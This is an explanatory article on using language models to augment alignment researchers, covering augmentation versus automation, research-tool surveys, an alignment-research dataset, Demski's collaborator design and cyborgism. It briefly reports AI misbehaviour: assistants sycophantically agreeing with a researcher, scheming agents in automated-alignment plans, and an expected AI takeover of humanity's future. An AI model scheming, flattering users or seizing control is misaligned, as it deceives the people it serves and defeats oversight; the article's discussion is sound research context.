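# Augmenting alignment researchers with language models

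## What does it mean to enhance a researcher with a language model?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Since 2022, some alignment researchers have proposed using language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to make themselves more capable. In cyborgism, the best-known version of this idea, a person steers a model closely and supplies all the goals. The two competing proposals are to raise human intelligence by biological means and to hand the research to AI systems that work largely on their own.

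The field has an empirical part and a conceptual part, and a tool may help with one far more than with the other. Empirical alignment research trains and tests models and learns from the results. One example is weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model has to learn from a weaker teacher. In Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, the work of the company that makes the Claude models, the weak model stands in for people and the strong one for the much more capable systems that people may one day have to oversee. The experimenters score each method by the share of the performance gap it recovers:

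PGR = (strong model taught by the weak one − weak model) ÷ (strong model at its best − weak model)

If the weak model gets 60% of answers right and the strong model could get at most 90%, a new method that brings the strong model to 75% scores 0.5. Anyone with an idea for a better method can run it and get a score.

Conceptual alignment research seeks definitions, theories and arguments, and gets little feedback from experiments. A typical task is to say what it means for an AI system to have a goal, precisely enough that two researchers would agree on whether a given system has one. No training run shows that such a definition is right. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, draws a similar line, calling work conceptual if people can't check it by experiment or formal methods. He thinks a lot of alignment research resembles biology, physics or computer science,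 where human judges have a better record than in philosophy or in speculation about the future.

### Base models, assistants and agents

A base model is a language model whose only training is to predict text. It takes the text so far, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. For a prompt c, the probability of a whole continuation is the product of the steps:

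P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ | c) = P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | c, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Because each step involves random sampling, the same prompt can give a different continuation each time, and one unlikely word near the start can change everything after it. Given the prompt "The hardest part of alignment is", the model may continue with a paragraph about measurement in one run and a complaint about funding in the next. The continuation won't necessarily help the reader, since the model may follow a question with more questions, as on an exam sheet, instead of an answer.

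For this reason some alignment researchers describe a base model as a simulator, something that continues any text or character and has no goals of its own. It is unclear whether this description would hold for much stronger models. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, has argued that a true generative model could safely produce alignment research, and that the difficulty is making sure training has produced one, rather than a system that has started pursuing goals.

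Developers make a tuned assistant by training a base model further, usually on examples of good replies and on people's judgements of which reply is better. The assistant still produces text one token at a time, but this training shifts the probabilities towards the replies of a single helpful character. As a result, the assistant follows instructions and holds a conversation, and its answers to the same question tend to vary less. An agent is an AI system that chooses actions towards a goal over many steps with little human help. A tuned assistant becomes an agent when a developer lets it run code, read the output and decide what to try next.

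### One research question, four kinds of help

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model that has learned to admit its mistakes in programming will also admit its mistakes in medical advice.

She might ask an assistant for ways to measure admissions, choose one, have the assistant write the test code, and read the transcripts herself. This is augmentation, because she uses a tool to do more and still directs the work. Or she might give the question to an agent and come back to a finished report. That is automation, because the agent has done the task in her place. The difference is who makes the decisions along the way, such as what counts as an admission and which odd result deserves a second look.

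Now suppose that she keeps directing the work and that the study takes her four days instead of three weeks. If she would have run the same study anyway, the language model has sped her up. It would enhance her if it made her able to solve problems that were previously beyond her, both while she uses it and afterwards. Say she had been stuck because she could not tell a model that recognises its mistake from one that merely gives in to an accusing user. While working through a language model's suggestions, she works out how the two differ, which lets her design a test she could not have designed before. A month later, she applies that distinction to another problem without using a language model.

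Speed-up and enhancement are hard to separate in extreme cases, because a person with unlimited time might work out almost anything. A workable test is whether the researcher could have reached the same result with more time alone. Automation can also produce discoveries, since an agent could find a distinction by itself that researchers had missed. This would add to the field's knowledge, but the researcher would be no better at her work unless she studied the result.

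Discussions of the subject often fail to distinguish between different kinds of AI assistance. A forum post from the days of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, sorted the meanings of "automating alignment research" into three overlapping levels, each with less human involvement than the last. At Level 1, AI systems help people work faster through brainstorming, autocompletion and summaries. At Level 2, they make original contributions, such as an insight into the nature of intelligence, a problem that everyone had overlooked, or a whole alignment proposal. At Level 3, people entrust an aligned system with building its own successor and doing all the alignment research that requires.

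The post placed the technology of its time firmly at Level 1. Models were good at completing code but poor at explaining complex ideas, and when given existing ideas, they produced similar-sounding ones. One reader doubted that Level 2 was near, because there was too little training data. Minerva, a Google model for mathematics, had learned from about 5 billion tokens of worked material, while all existing alignment research came to perhaps 100 million tokens, little of it clear and correct solutions.

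Later evidence weakens part of that doubt. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its AI agents had devised methods against ten known alignment failures, and that the best of these beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. The agents did no better when they started from human ideas. Their methods also carried over to a held-out benchmark and to models up to 4.7 times larger than the one they had worked on. All this is empirical Level 2 work. The failures were already well characterised and the results were scored on benchmarks, so the experiment did not test the conceptual part of alignment research.

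Level 3 has also become a concrete plan, which *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes in order to warn against it. Under this plan, developers build agents that can do empirical safety work, confirm that the agents are not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective), use them to build the safety case for each new generation, and hand over the main responsibility once agents outperform people at every relevant task.

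The levels leave out the case where a person thinks better because of the machine. Level 1 is speed-up by definition, and from Level 2 onwards the new ideas come from the machine. An older literature covers the missing case.

### From the intelligence-amplifier to new ways of thinking

Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, compared the search for cleverer people to a Roman engineer's wish for stronger slaves. People gained mechanical power by learning to direct sources outside their own muscles, and he thought they could gain intellectual power in the same way, by building machines, which he said "can start today". His argument depends on the claim that intelligence is selection. Ideas are easy to produce. A child who doodles at random will sooner or later write a correct trigonometric identity, but the child is not a mathematician, because he or she writes the false variants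 just as readily.

If intelligence is selection, then a small choice that sets off a larger one amplifies intelligence. A man who picks one of two plumbers makes a selection of one bit. His secretary, who then finds the plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory, makes a selection of log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits. In Ashby's design, a person likewise states what a solution must satisfy, and the machine rejects random candidates until one fits. This comes close to automation because the machine does most of the selecting. By contrast, when a researcher reads many continuations from a base model and keeps the good ones, the model supplies the variety and the researcher does the selecting.

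In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) credited Ashby with the term "intelligence amplifier". He at first rejected the term because he didn't want to raise anyone's native intelligence. He came to accept it because he located the extra intelligence in a system made up of a person, language, artifacts, methods of work and the training to use them. His definition of augmentation covers both gains distinguished above, "speedier solutions" and solutions to problems that "before seemed insoluble".

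Engelbart also explained how the first kind of gain might turn into the second. He imagined a writing machine that copies any passage of an old draft when the writer moves a stylus over it. At first it only saves typing. But a writer who can rearrange a draft easily can write down thoughts in any order, sort them later, and so keep track of more complicated trains of thought than before. A change in a low-level skill thus affects all the skills built on it. Engelbart gave this as a reason to study the whole system, and said that people would have to find the overall effect by experiment because no existing theory could predict it.

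Carter and Nielsen (2017), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*, brought AI into this tradition. They contrast two views of what computers are for. In one, people outsource cognition by asking the computer a question and taking its answer. In the other, the computer gives people new representations and operations, which they internalize and use to think, as earlier generations did with algebra and maps.

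Their main example is a tool for designing fonts. An image of a letter at 64 by 64 pixels needs 4,096 numbers. A neural network, after training on more than 50,000 fonts, can generate the letter from just 40. To build a control for boldness, the user picks some bold fonts and some that are not bold, and the program subtracts the average 40-number description of the second group from that of the first. Adding a little of this difference to any font makes it bolder:

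new font = old font + α × (average of bold fonts − average of non-bold fonts)

where α sets the amount. The result is better than simply thickening the lines. When the tool makes a capital A bolder it lowers the crossbar and so keeps the enclosed white space open, as professional designers do for legibility. Nobody had programmed the rule. The network picked it up from examples, and a novice can now see it at work and, the authors hope, learn to think in such terms.

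They acknowledge that the network drops the tail from many capital Qs, and that a model that perfectly reproduces its training data can only recombine what is there, which suits craft work better than inventing new principles. Their evidence consists of demonstrations. They did not measure whether people who had used the tool became better at designing without it, and they concede that the criterion, helping people think in new ways, is subjective and hard to measure.

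Engelbart attributes the gain to the person and the tools as a unit, and it may vanish when the tools are taken away, whereas the two later authors aim to change the person's own thinking. Enhancement as defined above covers both, but an experiment that tests people only while they have the tool can detect only the first kind.

### Why software, and not biology

Some people in the field believe the main shortage is of human ability. TsviBT argues in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* that creating artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI system with general abilities at or above the human level) raises philosophical problems that nobody alive can solve in the available time. He wants there to be many people seven standard deviations above the average in cognitive ability, a level that would occur by chance in about one in a trillion births.

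His preferred route is to choose or edit the genes of future children, who then have to grow up. *FAQ: Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?*, which defends that route, puts the resulting delay at 15 to 20 years. A reader's comment on *New cause area: human intelligence amplification* (2026) estimates that it would take 20 to 25 years for such a child to become an active researcher.

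Treating adults might not be quicker, because the methods do not exist yet. According to TsviBT's survey, editing genes in an adult brain might at best add two or three standard deviations, and current implants offer fewer than 10,000 connections to the brain, when more than a million would probably be needed. Each trial of an adult method could take months or years and would yield a single data point, according to the FAQ, so development might well take decades.

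A researcher who already knows the field can start using a language model without waiting, stop if it gets in the way, and switch to a better one when it comes out. For anyone who thinks that alignment needs cleverer researchers and expects AGI within ten or fifteen years, this is close to a decisive advantage, provided the tools help enough. But TsviBT dismisses language models as a means of strong amplification with the single word "no".

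The argument from time also depends on how sure one is about when AGI will arrive. The FAQ works through a case in which AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year if it has not arrived already, so the chance that it has not arrived after n years is 0.95ⁿ. A biological programme that makes the world safe in year 40 instead of year 50 lowers the total risk by 0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰, or about five percentage points. At a yearly chance of 10%, the gain shrinks to about one point. Slow methods therefore keep some value even for people who expect AGI fairly soon. But by the same formula, the chance that AGI arrives before a child born today turns 20 is about 64% at 5% a year and about 88% at 10%, which favours faster methods.

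### Better humans and artificial researchers are different bets

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, has urged humanity to back off from the alignment problem and augment itself before trying to solve it with a clever theory. One reply in the forum discussion called this a worse version of OpenAI's alignment plan, because OpenAI also meant to create better alignment researchers first. Another reader objected that the two proposals have little in common. Augmenting people is a biology problem, in which we try to make beings whose values we presume to be acceptable more intelligent. With artificial researchers, we presume the intelligence and try to make the aims acceptable, which is a computer science problem and the alignment problem itself.

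The risks differ accordingly. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, has argued that an AI system able to do the hard parts of alignment would have to understand how to control minds, which would make it capable of many dangerous things. Ethan Perez, another alignment researcher, is unsure whether a system must seek power to do useful research, or whether the research ability or the power-seeking would appear first.

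Critics of this contrast argue that if advanced AI is worrying because nobody can take apart and check such a complex system, then a person with an IQ above 300 and ordinary human drives for status should be worrying too. Those who trust augmented people more reply that humans already care about one another to some degree and that a moderate change to the brain would probably preserve this, whereas a language model's good behaviour is little evidence of its internal goals.

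A researcher who works with a language model falls between the two cases. Her brain and values stay the same, so the worry about altered humans hardly applies. But some of the thinking now comes from the kind of AI system whose aims are in doubt, and her protection is her own ability to judge its output. Experiments can back up that judgement in empirical work, but in conceptual work she has to rely mostly on arguments, which the model may have supplied.

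## Which tools have been proposed for alignment researchers since 2022?

Most tools proposed for alignment researchers are for ordinary research tasks, such as finding papers, commenting on drafts and programming experiments. In March 2022, a team at AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small groups work on AI safety projects, surveyed alignment researchers in an early attempt to find out which tools they wanted. The team published the results that December. It wanted to have interfaces, data and engineers in place before the next big improvement in language models, so that alignment research would benefit from a stronger model within months of its release.

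Twenty-two people replied. The team asked them to assume that each proposed tool would work, even if GPT-3 was too weak to run it, so the answers show which tools researchers wanted, not which ones had helped them. The team also used GPT-3 to extract the key points from the written replies, so those summaries are a little less reliable than the individual replies the team published.

### How the 22 researchers worked

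Respondents spent most of their time reading, talking with colleagues, writing and brainstorming, but the mix depended on the kind of research. Conceptual researchers mostly read papers and read and commented on posts at the Alignment Forum, the field's curated discussion site. Their next most common activities were writing notes, summarising research, connecting ideas and writing posts. Those who programmed experiments or studied the internals of trained networks spent far more time on code than on anything else, including fixing bugs that appear when a training run needs several graphics processors. One of them estimated that coding and debugging took 70 to 75% of the time spent on such work.

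Some researchers spent relatively little time on activities they valued highly. One who ran reinforcement learning experiments spent 50% of their time programming, 20% reading and 15% developing ideas, but thought developing ideas probably mattered most. Another spent about 5% talking with knowledgeable people and called these conversations very important. A third spent less than 2% discussing ideas and found it the most valuable activity, but lacked the contacts to do more of it. Conversation was also the most common answer when the team asked where insights came from.

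Writing is awkward to build tools for. One respondent spent 45% of their time writing and editing blog posts, but much of that went into working out ideas, few of which were clear beforehand. A program that turned rough notes into a finished post would save many of those hours, but it might also remove the thinking that happens during writing.

Eleven respondents used Google Docs to organise notes and drafts, 6 used pen and paper, and 5 used Roam Research, a program for linked notes. Obsidian, Notion, plain text files and the editor of the forum LessWrong had 3 mentions each. Nobody named a language model. This spread matters for building an assistant, which can only use notes that it can read. One respondent had more ideas than they could organise and kept some on paper for secrecy, where no search program could find them.

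### What they asked for

Respondents complained most often about reading. There were too many papers and posts, the signal-to-noise ratio was getting worse, and difficult texts were slow to get through. Respondents also found it hard to write accessibly, come up with ideas, formulate problems, turn an idea into a running experiment, and do the mathematics. Several lacked feedback, and one thought the biggest obstacle was not knowing whether an idea was good or worth sharing.

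When the team offered a list of possible tools, many respondents strongly agreed that they would benefit from an AI version of their favourite alignment researcher that commented on their writing. Summaries of alignment research were also popular. Respondents were less interested in a mirror of the Alignment Forum on which GPT would write posts and comments for people to vote on.

The free-text answers were more specific. One person wanted a mathematics specialist that would formalize intuitive ideas, suggest conjectures, try to prove them, and explain the result in English. Another wanted to break a question into smaller ones in something like an argument map, with a model suggesting possible answers and ways to split the problem. Others asked for a chatbot attached to each paper, a way to get unstuck while brainstorming, and a program that rewrites a passage in the middle of a draft, taking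 account of the text around it.

The list also included a tool for expanding an outline into a full research post. One respondent wanted it to develop the arguments far enough to show whether they worked and to repair those that did not, instead of filling the gaps as persuasively as possible. Training a model to continue text does not obviously make it produce sound arguments over persuasive ones, so this request is much harder to meet than a request for more text.

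Some respondents expected tools to do harm even if they worked as intended. If posts became easier to write, they argued, the forum would fill with poorly thought-out ones and readers would overlook good ideas from newcomers. One doubted that better handling of the literature would help alignment much, because the field might instead lack an understanding of a few people's odd, half-formed ideas. Another expected the most valuable tools to arrive too late because they would need very capable AI.

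The survey's 22 volunteers are too few to represent the field, and people who answer a survey about research tools are probably more interested in them than most researchers are. The survey is still useful as a list of needs, especially because it distinguishes what takes up most of researchers' time from the work they value.

### A small library for a small field

Software that answers questions about alignment research needs a collection of that research. Members of the team assembled one, which Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) describe in *Understanding AI alignment research*. Alignment researchers publish on forums and personal websites as well as in papers, so an ordinary academic database would have missed much of their work. The team members downloaded forum posts, converted books to plain text, transcribed recorded talks with speech recognition and paid contractors to correct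 the transcripts.

| Source | Items |
|---|---|
| Alignment Forum posts | 2,138 |
| Blogs and personal websites | 1,326 |
| Alignment preprints, selected by hand | 707 |
| Wiki entries | 582 |
| Transcripts of talks and interviews | 494 |
| Newsletter summaries | 420 |
| Reports and other articles | 372 |
| Books | 23 |
| LessWrong posts, mostly for comparison | 28,252 |
| AI preprints cited by the alignment preprints | 1,679 |
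| Quantum physics preprints, for comparison | 1,000 |
| AI preprints added by a classifier | 4,621 |

The classifier in the last row estimates how likely a paper is to be alignment research. When tested on telling alignment papers from papers that they cited, it scored an AUC of 0.75, which means it gives a random alignment paper a higher score than a random cited paper three times out of four. The test was hard because the cited papers are often on nearby subjects, but the added papers are still less certain to belong than the 707 that people selected.

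Kirchner and colleagues also sorted 3,201 articles into five groups by the similarity of their titles and opening text. The largest group, with 988 articles, covered the foundations of alignment, or work on making its basic concepts rigorous. Such theoretical work tended to appear on the Alignment Forum, while applied work tended to appear in preprints. A search tool limited to academic papers would therefore be more useful to applied researchers than to theoretical ones.

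The whole collection contains 89.2 million tokens. GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion, more than 3,000 times as many, so nobody could train a capable language model on alignment writing alone. Developers have to start with a general model and either fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on the collection, or look up relevant passages for it while it works.

Fine-tuning can work with a small amount of text, because the general model has already been trained on the language and much of the subject. The content of the text then matters more than its size. The raw document count overstates how much of the text is about alignment, since about two thirds of the documents are LessWrong posts, many of them on other subjects. Most of the rest is finished writing. A post presents the argument its author settled on and usually leaves out the false starts, the questions from colleagues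 and the reasons for dropping an idea. A model fine-tuned on such posts could learn to imitate the style of alignment research without learning how to help someone do it.

### Searching, reading, criticising and formalising

The simplest use of a library is to search it by meaning. A program first turns every document, or every passage, into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. Kirchner and colleagues used lists of 768 numbers for each article. The program does the same with the user's question and compares the two, often by the cosine of the angle between them:

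similarity(q, d) = (q · d) ÷ (|q| × |d|)

Here q stands for the question and d for the document. A value near 1 means the two lists point in nearly the same direction, and a value near 0 means the texts have little in common. Someone who asks whether a model might behave well only until its training ends can then find posts about "deceptive alignment" without knowing the term. One survey respondent had wanted this ability after losing time thinking through ideas that others had already published under different names.

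A question-answering tool adds a step called retrieval-augmented generation. It puts the best-matching passages into a language model's prompt and has the model answer from them, ideally with references so the reader can check the answer against the passages. If the library lacks the right passage or the search misses it, the model may instead write an equally fluent answer from its general training.

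Elicit, from the research organisation Ought, applies language models to academic literature. A user types a question, and the program finds relevant papers and summarises each paper's findings on it. AISafety.info, a website that answers common questions about AI safety, runs a chatbot that draws on a narrower set of sources. In the comments on Abram Demski's essay *LLMs for Alignment Research* (2024), people familiar with the chatbot listed these sources as the site's own articles, the wiki Arbital, preprints, and posts on three forums, provided the posts seemed relevant and had enough votes from readers. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 at the time, and the team expected to move it to Claude 3 soon.

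The team expected the chatbot to be useful mainly for accessing existing knowledge. The team had also made a version for researchers that let them choose the model and the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a conversation begins), and considered adding a prompt for brainstorming. The vote threshold keeps out weak posts, but it can also exclude unpopular or unfinished ideas that a conceptual researcher may be looking for.

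For a digest, unlike a search, the program has to predict what the researcher would want to know. Jacques Thibodeau, an independent alignment researcher who had helped build the dataset, planned one in 2024. It would keep a record of each researcher's interests and open questions, search new and old papers for passages relevant to those questions, and send them by email or as notifications in the researcher's code editor. He also wanted a model to review the researcher's current project periodically and make suggestions in a side panel. Because too many suggestions would break people's concentration, he considered holding them until the end of a work session.

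Irrelevant suggestions take up the researcher's attention every day. When the program wrongly passes over a paper, that paper never appears in the digest, so the researcher has no reason to correct the mistake. A digest also tends to favor papers that match the researcher's recorded interests, which helps them keep up with a topic but is less likely to show them an observation from another field that changes the question they are asking.

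Thibodeau's list included a simulated paper reviewer to comment on drafts. Such a tool gives a model the draft, instructions on what to look for, and perhaps earlier reviews or a particular researcher's writings, and the model lists objections. People interviewed for the survey wanted the objections attached to particular passages, like comments in Google Docs, so that they could see which step each one challenged. A model imitating a known researcher can raise objections that the researcher has often made in print, but it is unclear whether it would raise the right objection to a new idea, which is where researchers most need one.

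Early assistants could also fail as critics by making an author more confident without giving a reason for it. Demski found that Claude and GPT-4 by default agreed enthusiastically with him and summarized his own points back to him.

For a stricter check, a researcher can describe an idea in ordinary language and have the model formalise it by proposing definitions, axioms and a claim to prove. Demski suggested connecting language models to proof assistants and teaching the models to choose which parts of a conversation to formalise. Proof assistants are programs that accept a proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules, so they would reject a fluent but mistaken proof.

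The check does not cover the hardest part of conceptual work. Suppose a researcher defines a system as having a goal if its actions keep bringing some quantity back to a fixed value. A thermostat fits this definition. A proof assistant can confirm theorems about all systems that fit the definition, but people have to decide whether a thermostat should count as having a goal. The model could contribute to that argument, though not to the proof, by producing the thermostat example.

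### Demski's collaborator

Demski works on the mathematical and philosophical side of alignment. The 2022 dataset lists him among the most prolific authors on the foundations of alignment, with 94 articles. He had found language models much more useful for programming than for his alignment research, and *LLMs for Alignment Research* proposes a way to close that gap. He reports no systematic experiments, and most of his experience was with versions of Claude older than Claude 3.

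Demski starts with an example from his brother, who once opened a conversation with Bing's chatbot by writing that he was thinking about making a role-playing game. The chatbot replied with a sensible list of general advice, but the brother had a specific game in mind and had not finished describing it. Demski compares this to a nervous intern who runs off to write a report after hearing one sentence. A collaborator would have asked what kind of game it was and given advice only once the outline of the idea was clear.

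Answering too early does more harm in research, because the person often does not know yet what the question is. Suppose a researcher says that she is unsure whether a model's stated reasons are its real reasons. An assistant could list ten known methods for testing this, or it could ask which observation made her doubt it. Her answer might show that she is worried about something else, and her next step would then depend on the conversation rather than on a list anyone could have looked up.

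Demski sees several causes for the preference for assistants that deliver finished work. Their training data is easier to get, since a model can learn to make whole pictures from finished pictures alone, while data on how artists revise them is scarcer. A button that produces the result is also easier to imagine than a good way of working together, which requires knowing how experts do their jobs. And managers who control budgets like the idea of the button. Demski's brother, who dealt with the code itself, worked with the model step by step, while his employer looked forward to ordering code with such a button.

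Demski proposes that engineers build better tools in partnership with alignment researchers, who would try them on real problems and report where they fail. A partnership could range from two people to two organisations. The result might be an assistant for many kinds of safety researchers, which he compares to a wiki for the community. People would contribute facts and examples of conversations that had helped their research.

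This depends on better feedback than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which shows the developer whether a user was pleased but not what was wrong, such as an invented reference. Demski regards a language model as a good guess at what people might write, so one should expect it to cite plausible but non-existent papers when it lacks the facts. The remedy is to supply the facts and make sure the model uses them from then on.

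His proposed interface works on the model's constitution, a written set of principles that guides its answers. The term comes from Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with feedback based on such principles. The steps are as follows:

1. The user highlights the faulty part of an answer.
2. The model suggests several corrections, and the user picks one or writes another.
3. The model drafts amendments to its constitution that would catch the same fault in future, and the user again picks or writes one.
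4. The program shows how the amended model would answer other questions, looking especially for side effects.
5. The user revises the amendment until the examples look right, and then saves it.

Suppose the model keeps agreeing with a researcher's proofs. She might write an amendment telling it to look for an error before commenting on anything else. The preview might then show that it also criticizes half-formed ideas during brainstorming, when she wants help developing them. She could limit the amendment to arguments she presents as complete. Without the preview, she would discover the problem weeks later or conclude that the model had become less helpful.

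Demski had seen such side effects in Claude, which tended to bring up Constitutional AI as the solution whenever he discussed alignment with it, sometimes with incoherent arguments. He assumed that Anthropic had only wanted Claude to know some facts about how it was made. He took this as evidence that a little training can change a large model's behavior broadly, in intelligent but unwanted ways, which makes the preview important.

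According to a private source whom Demski considered reliable, fine-tuning generalizes this well only in models with more than roughly 40 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), but in 2024 individuals and small groups could afford to fine-tune only models of around 8 billion. They could instead put amendments into a larger model's prompt, but this would change the model less deeply.

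Some readers questioned how Demski used the models. He said that he typically wrote many pages about a topic, occasionally pressing enter and skimming the replies because they were bad. One commenter, who asked one question at a time, reworded it and generated several answers, got good results on vague technical questions but had never succeeded with a long conversation. The collaborator depends on a long shared context, where Demski and the commenter both found the models of 2024 weakest, so the design may have needed better models as much as better tools.

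### Why a tool cannot be the whole approach

Demski does not want assistants to substitute for ideas about alignment. OpenAI had announced a plan to build an automated alignment researcher and then run many copies of it. Demski objects that a plan to "use AI to accelerate X" needs an X. If X is itself "use AI to accelerate alignment", the plan leaves out what research the AI should accelerate.

Demski wants engineers to build tools for researchers "whose main approach to alignment IS NOT" building such tools. If a team's only alignment project is a research assistant, and it tests the assistant by how much it speeds up the team's own work, then every improvement to the assistant counts as progress. The team could work this way for years without learning how to give an AI system acceptable aims. Someone trying to prove that a certain kind of system will accept correction would test the tool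 on that problem, and people would notice if it didn't help.

A commenter objected that people who work on research assistants do not plan to leave them unsupervised. They imagine, for example, describing an experiment in ordinary language and having the AI carry it out quickly. Demski agreed about their intentions but still thought automation should not be the stated goal. His position allows a good deal of automation within a project, provided that someone has a view of the problem that does not come from the tool and can use it to judge whether the tool is helping.

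The same commenter saw little difference between the design and building generally useful AI that well-meaning people get to use first, since people planning data centres would also like a collaborator. Demski replied that feedback from safety researchers would mainly make the model better at helping with safety research. He conceded that the objection applies to proof assistants, because a model that formalises arguments well is useful in many fields.

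### From assistants to automated research

In July 2024 Thibodeau invited people to help build an Alignment Research Assistant inside the code editor VSCode. Besides the digests and the reviewer, he planned for it to answer one question across many papers, explain jargon and prerequisites, and provide ready-made prompts for alignment work and reusable code for experiments. He had earlier aimed to make alignment research 10 to 100 times more productive in the year before AI became dangerous enough to threaten humanity's survival. He gave himself two to three months to find out whether the assistant was useful to other researchers.

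He and Apart Research, an organisation that runs research events, also held a weekend hackathon with $2,000 in prizes. One of its problem statements was about a delay that search tools do not address: a researcher can try an idea in a notebook within 24 hours, but needs much longer to repeat the experiment with different models, datasets and interventions. Another was about how software might steer researchers towards better problems, on the grounds that efficiency means nothing if they work on the wrong one.

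A reader guessed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general assistant released the month before, could do each of the engineering tasks on the list with a single prompt. When a small team builds on another company's model, whatever it adds to make up for the model's weaknesses may become unnecessary with the next release. In October 2024, Thibodeau published a post about how much he was paying for ready-made AI productivity software.

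By 2025 he and Ronak Mehta, a machine-learning researcher, had founded Coordinal Research, which kept some of the assistant and added an automated researcher. Its Seed workflow is a form of augmentation, since a person still directs the project. It helps them refine an idea, connect it to open questions in the field, and turn it into a detailed specification with initial code. Coordinal's other system automates research, with a person involved mainly at the beginning and the end. It accepts a research plan or task, reads the background literature, writes the software, evaluates the results and produces a report.

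Coordinal estimated a cost of about $100 for a research target of reasonable size, excluding graphics processors. The founders intended to keep the main system private and let only vetted alignment researchers use it, but to publish the papers, benchmarks and code it produced. If full automation proved impossible, they expected the parts to remain useful for reviewing literature, programming experiments and analysing data. Their funding request described plans and early prototypes, not measurements of what the tools had done for researchers.

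Coordinal's founders argued that it was better to be too early than too late, because getting new AI systems into regular use takes time and safety researchers were already behind. The survey team had made a similar argument in 2022. The argument is strongest for slow work that a stronger model does not make obsolete, such as collecting sources, obtaining permission to use private data or learning which results to trust. It is weaker for features that the makers of general assistants can add themselves. Coordinal had little money to test the argument. It missed one funding round while becoming a non-profit, and its founders reported raising a first $10,000 from their public appeal.

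Thibodeau's interests moved further towards automation. His proposal *Assuring Trustworthy Reasoning of Automated AI Safety Research* concerns how far people can trust the reasoning of automated researchers, a question that hardly matters as long as a person does the reasoning. He has since written about physical defences against superintelligent AI that his startup might speed up, such as monitoring for dangerous biological agents.

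### Tools for reasoning in general

Other funders and builders have aimed to help anyone who has to make decisions about AI, not only alignment researchers. The Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered stipends of $25,000 to $50,000 and a shared office in the San Francisco Bay Area for twelve weeks from July to October 2025. It aimed to get people started on AI tools that help others understand complicated situations and act together. Fellows would work on roadmaps and prototypes and present them to possible funders at the end, and the foundation was willing to help some of them set up new organisations.

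The foundation, known as FLF, argued that leaders might misunderstand a fast-changing situation or fail to coordinate, and so cause a catastrophe that better information would have prevented. This route to safety differs from the survey team's. A tool that shows two governments where they actually disagree could be valuable even if it doesn't help anyone solve a technical alignment problem.

Some of the software would also suit researchers. In 2026 FLF set aside about $200,000 for a competition in epistemic case studies, with entries due by 19 July. It described its larger aim as a "full epistemic stack", a set of tools that show where a claim comes from, how the argument for it fits together and how people have assessed it. Such tools could show a conceptual researcher which premises an argument shares with an earlier one and whether anyone has answered the objections to those premises.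 This is close to the argument map that a respondent asked for in 2022.

### What researchers went on using

The dataset has the clearest record of use. Thibodeau reported in 2024 that someone on OpenAI's alignment team had used it and that, as far as he knew, Anthropic had used it for evaluations. It also became the source library for Stampy, the question-and-answer project connected with AISafety.info. Such a library can outlast the software built on it because a team can replace the model and keep the sources, as in the chatbot's planned move from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3. Elicit has also continued, as a research tool for the sciences in general.

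Empirical researchers now have tools that the 2022 list did not include. Anthropic names Petri, an automated auditing tool, as one of those that researchers at the company and elsewhere have developed to measure common failures such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In Petri, one model converses with the model under test and another scores the transcripts, so researchers don't have to write and read hundreds of conversations by hand. Automated researchers, such as the Anthropic agents that devised methods against known alignment failures in 2026, can also use such measurements.

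General assistants have taken over many of the other functions. They summarise papers, answer questions about them, comment on drafts and write code for experiments, and no alignment company has to maintain a separate program. Researchers had wanted help with programming, and the survey team noted in 2022 that tools such as GitHub Copilot, which completes code, were arriving without any special effort from the field. A specialised library still helps when the relevant source is an obscure forum post, and a private one helps when the source is a researcher's own notes.

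General assistants provide only part of what Demski's design called for. Users can write standing instructions and upload documents, which covers part of the shared context he wanted. But the assistants do not normally show how a new instruction would change their answers to unrelated questions before the user saves it. A longer memory also does not make an assistant ask the question that reveals what a researcher is confused about.

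## What is cyborgism?

Cyborgism is a plan for using base models to help a person think, while the person makes every decision about the direction of that thinking. Nicholas Kees Dupuis and janus, a researcher who publishes only under that name, described it in *Cyborgism* in February 2023. Dupuis wrote the main argument, and janus added an account of working with GPT-3. People at the AI safety company Conjecture helped develop the ideas, and its head, Connor Leahy, coined the word.

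Cyborgism's view of language models came from an earlier post on simulators, which janus wrote while at Conjecture. Alignment theory had mostly dealt with agents, because reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for succeeding at a task, had seemed the likely route to powerful AI. GPT-3 had learned by predicting text and had no evident aim, yet it could write characters who had aims. janus compared such a model to a law of physics, which governs how a scene changes from one moment to the next, whether it contains rocks or people with plans. A model can continue a story about a smuggler and a customs officer, including both characters' schemes, without sharing either character's goals.

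Janus concluded from this that a model whose objective is prediction can imitate agents with any goals and almost any level of competence. Whoever writes the prompt chooses which agent the model imitates, and can switch to another by changing the prompt. This conclusion holds only if training has produced a predictor, which is the step Hubinger considered difficult.

Dupuis expects an autonomous agent to eventually take control of the future from humanity unless people coordinate to prevent it. He therefore wants to get as much useful thinking as possible out of language models before that happens, without making it happen sooner. OpenAI had recently published a plan in which people would mostly oversee automated research assistants. Many had objected to it, but Dupuis saw no strong alternative that took the risks seriously and still used language models.

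### Four weaknesses, and the danger of repairing them

Dupuis thinks it is a mistake to look for tasks in the existing research process where a machine could replace a person, much as the first cars were carriages with an engine in place of the horse. He gives four reasons why base models are bad at such tasks.

Most basically, a base model lacks goal-directedness. It extends a document according to patterns in its training text, so a slight change in wording can produce a completely different result, whereas a person who wants a particular outcome corrects course after a disturbance.

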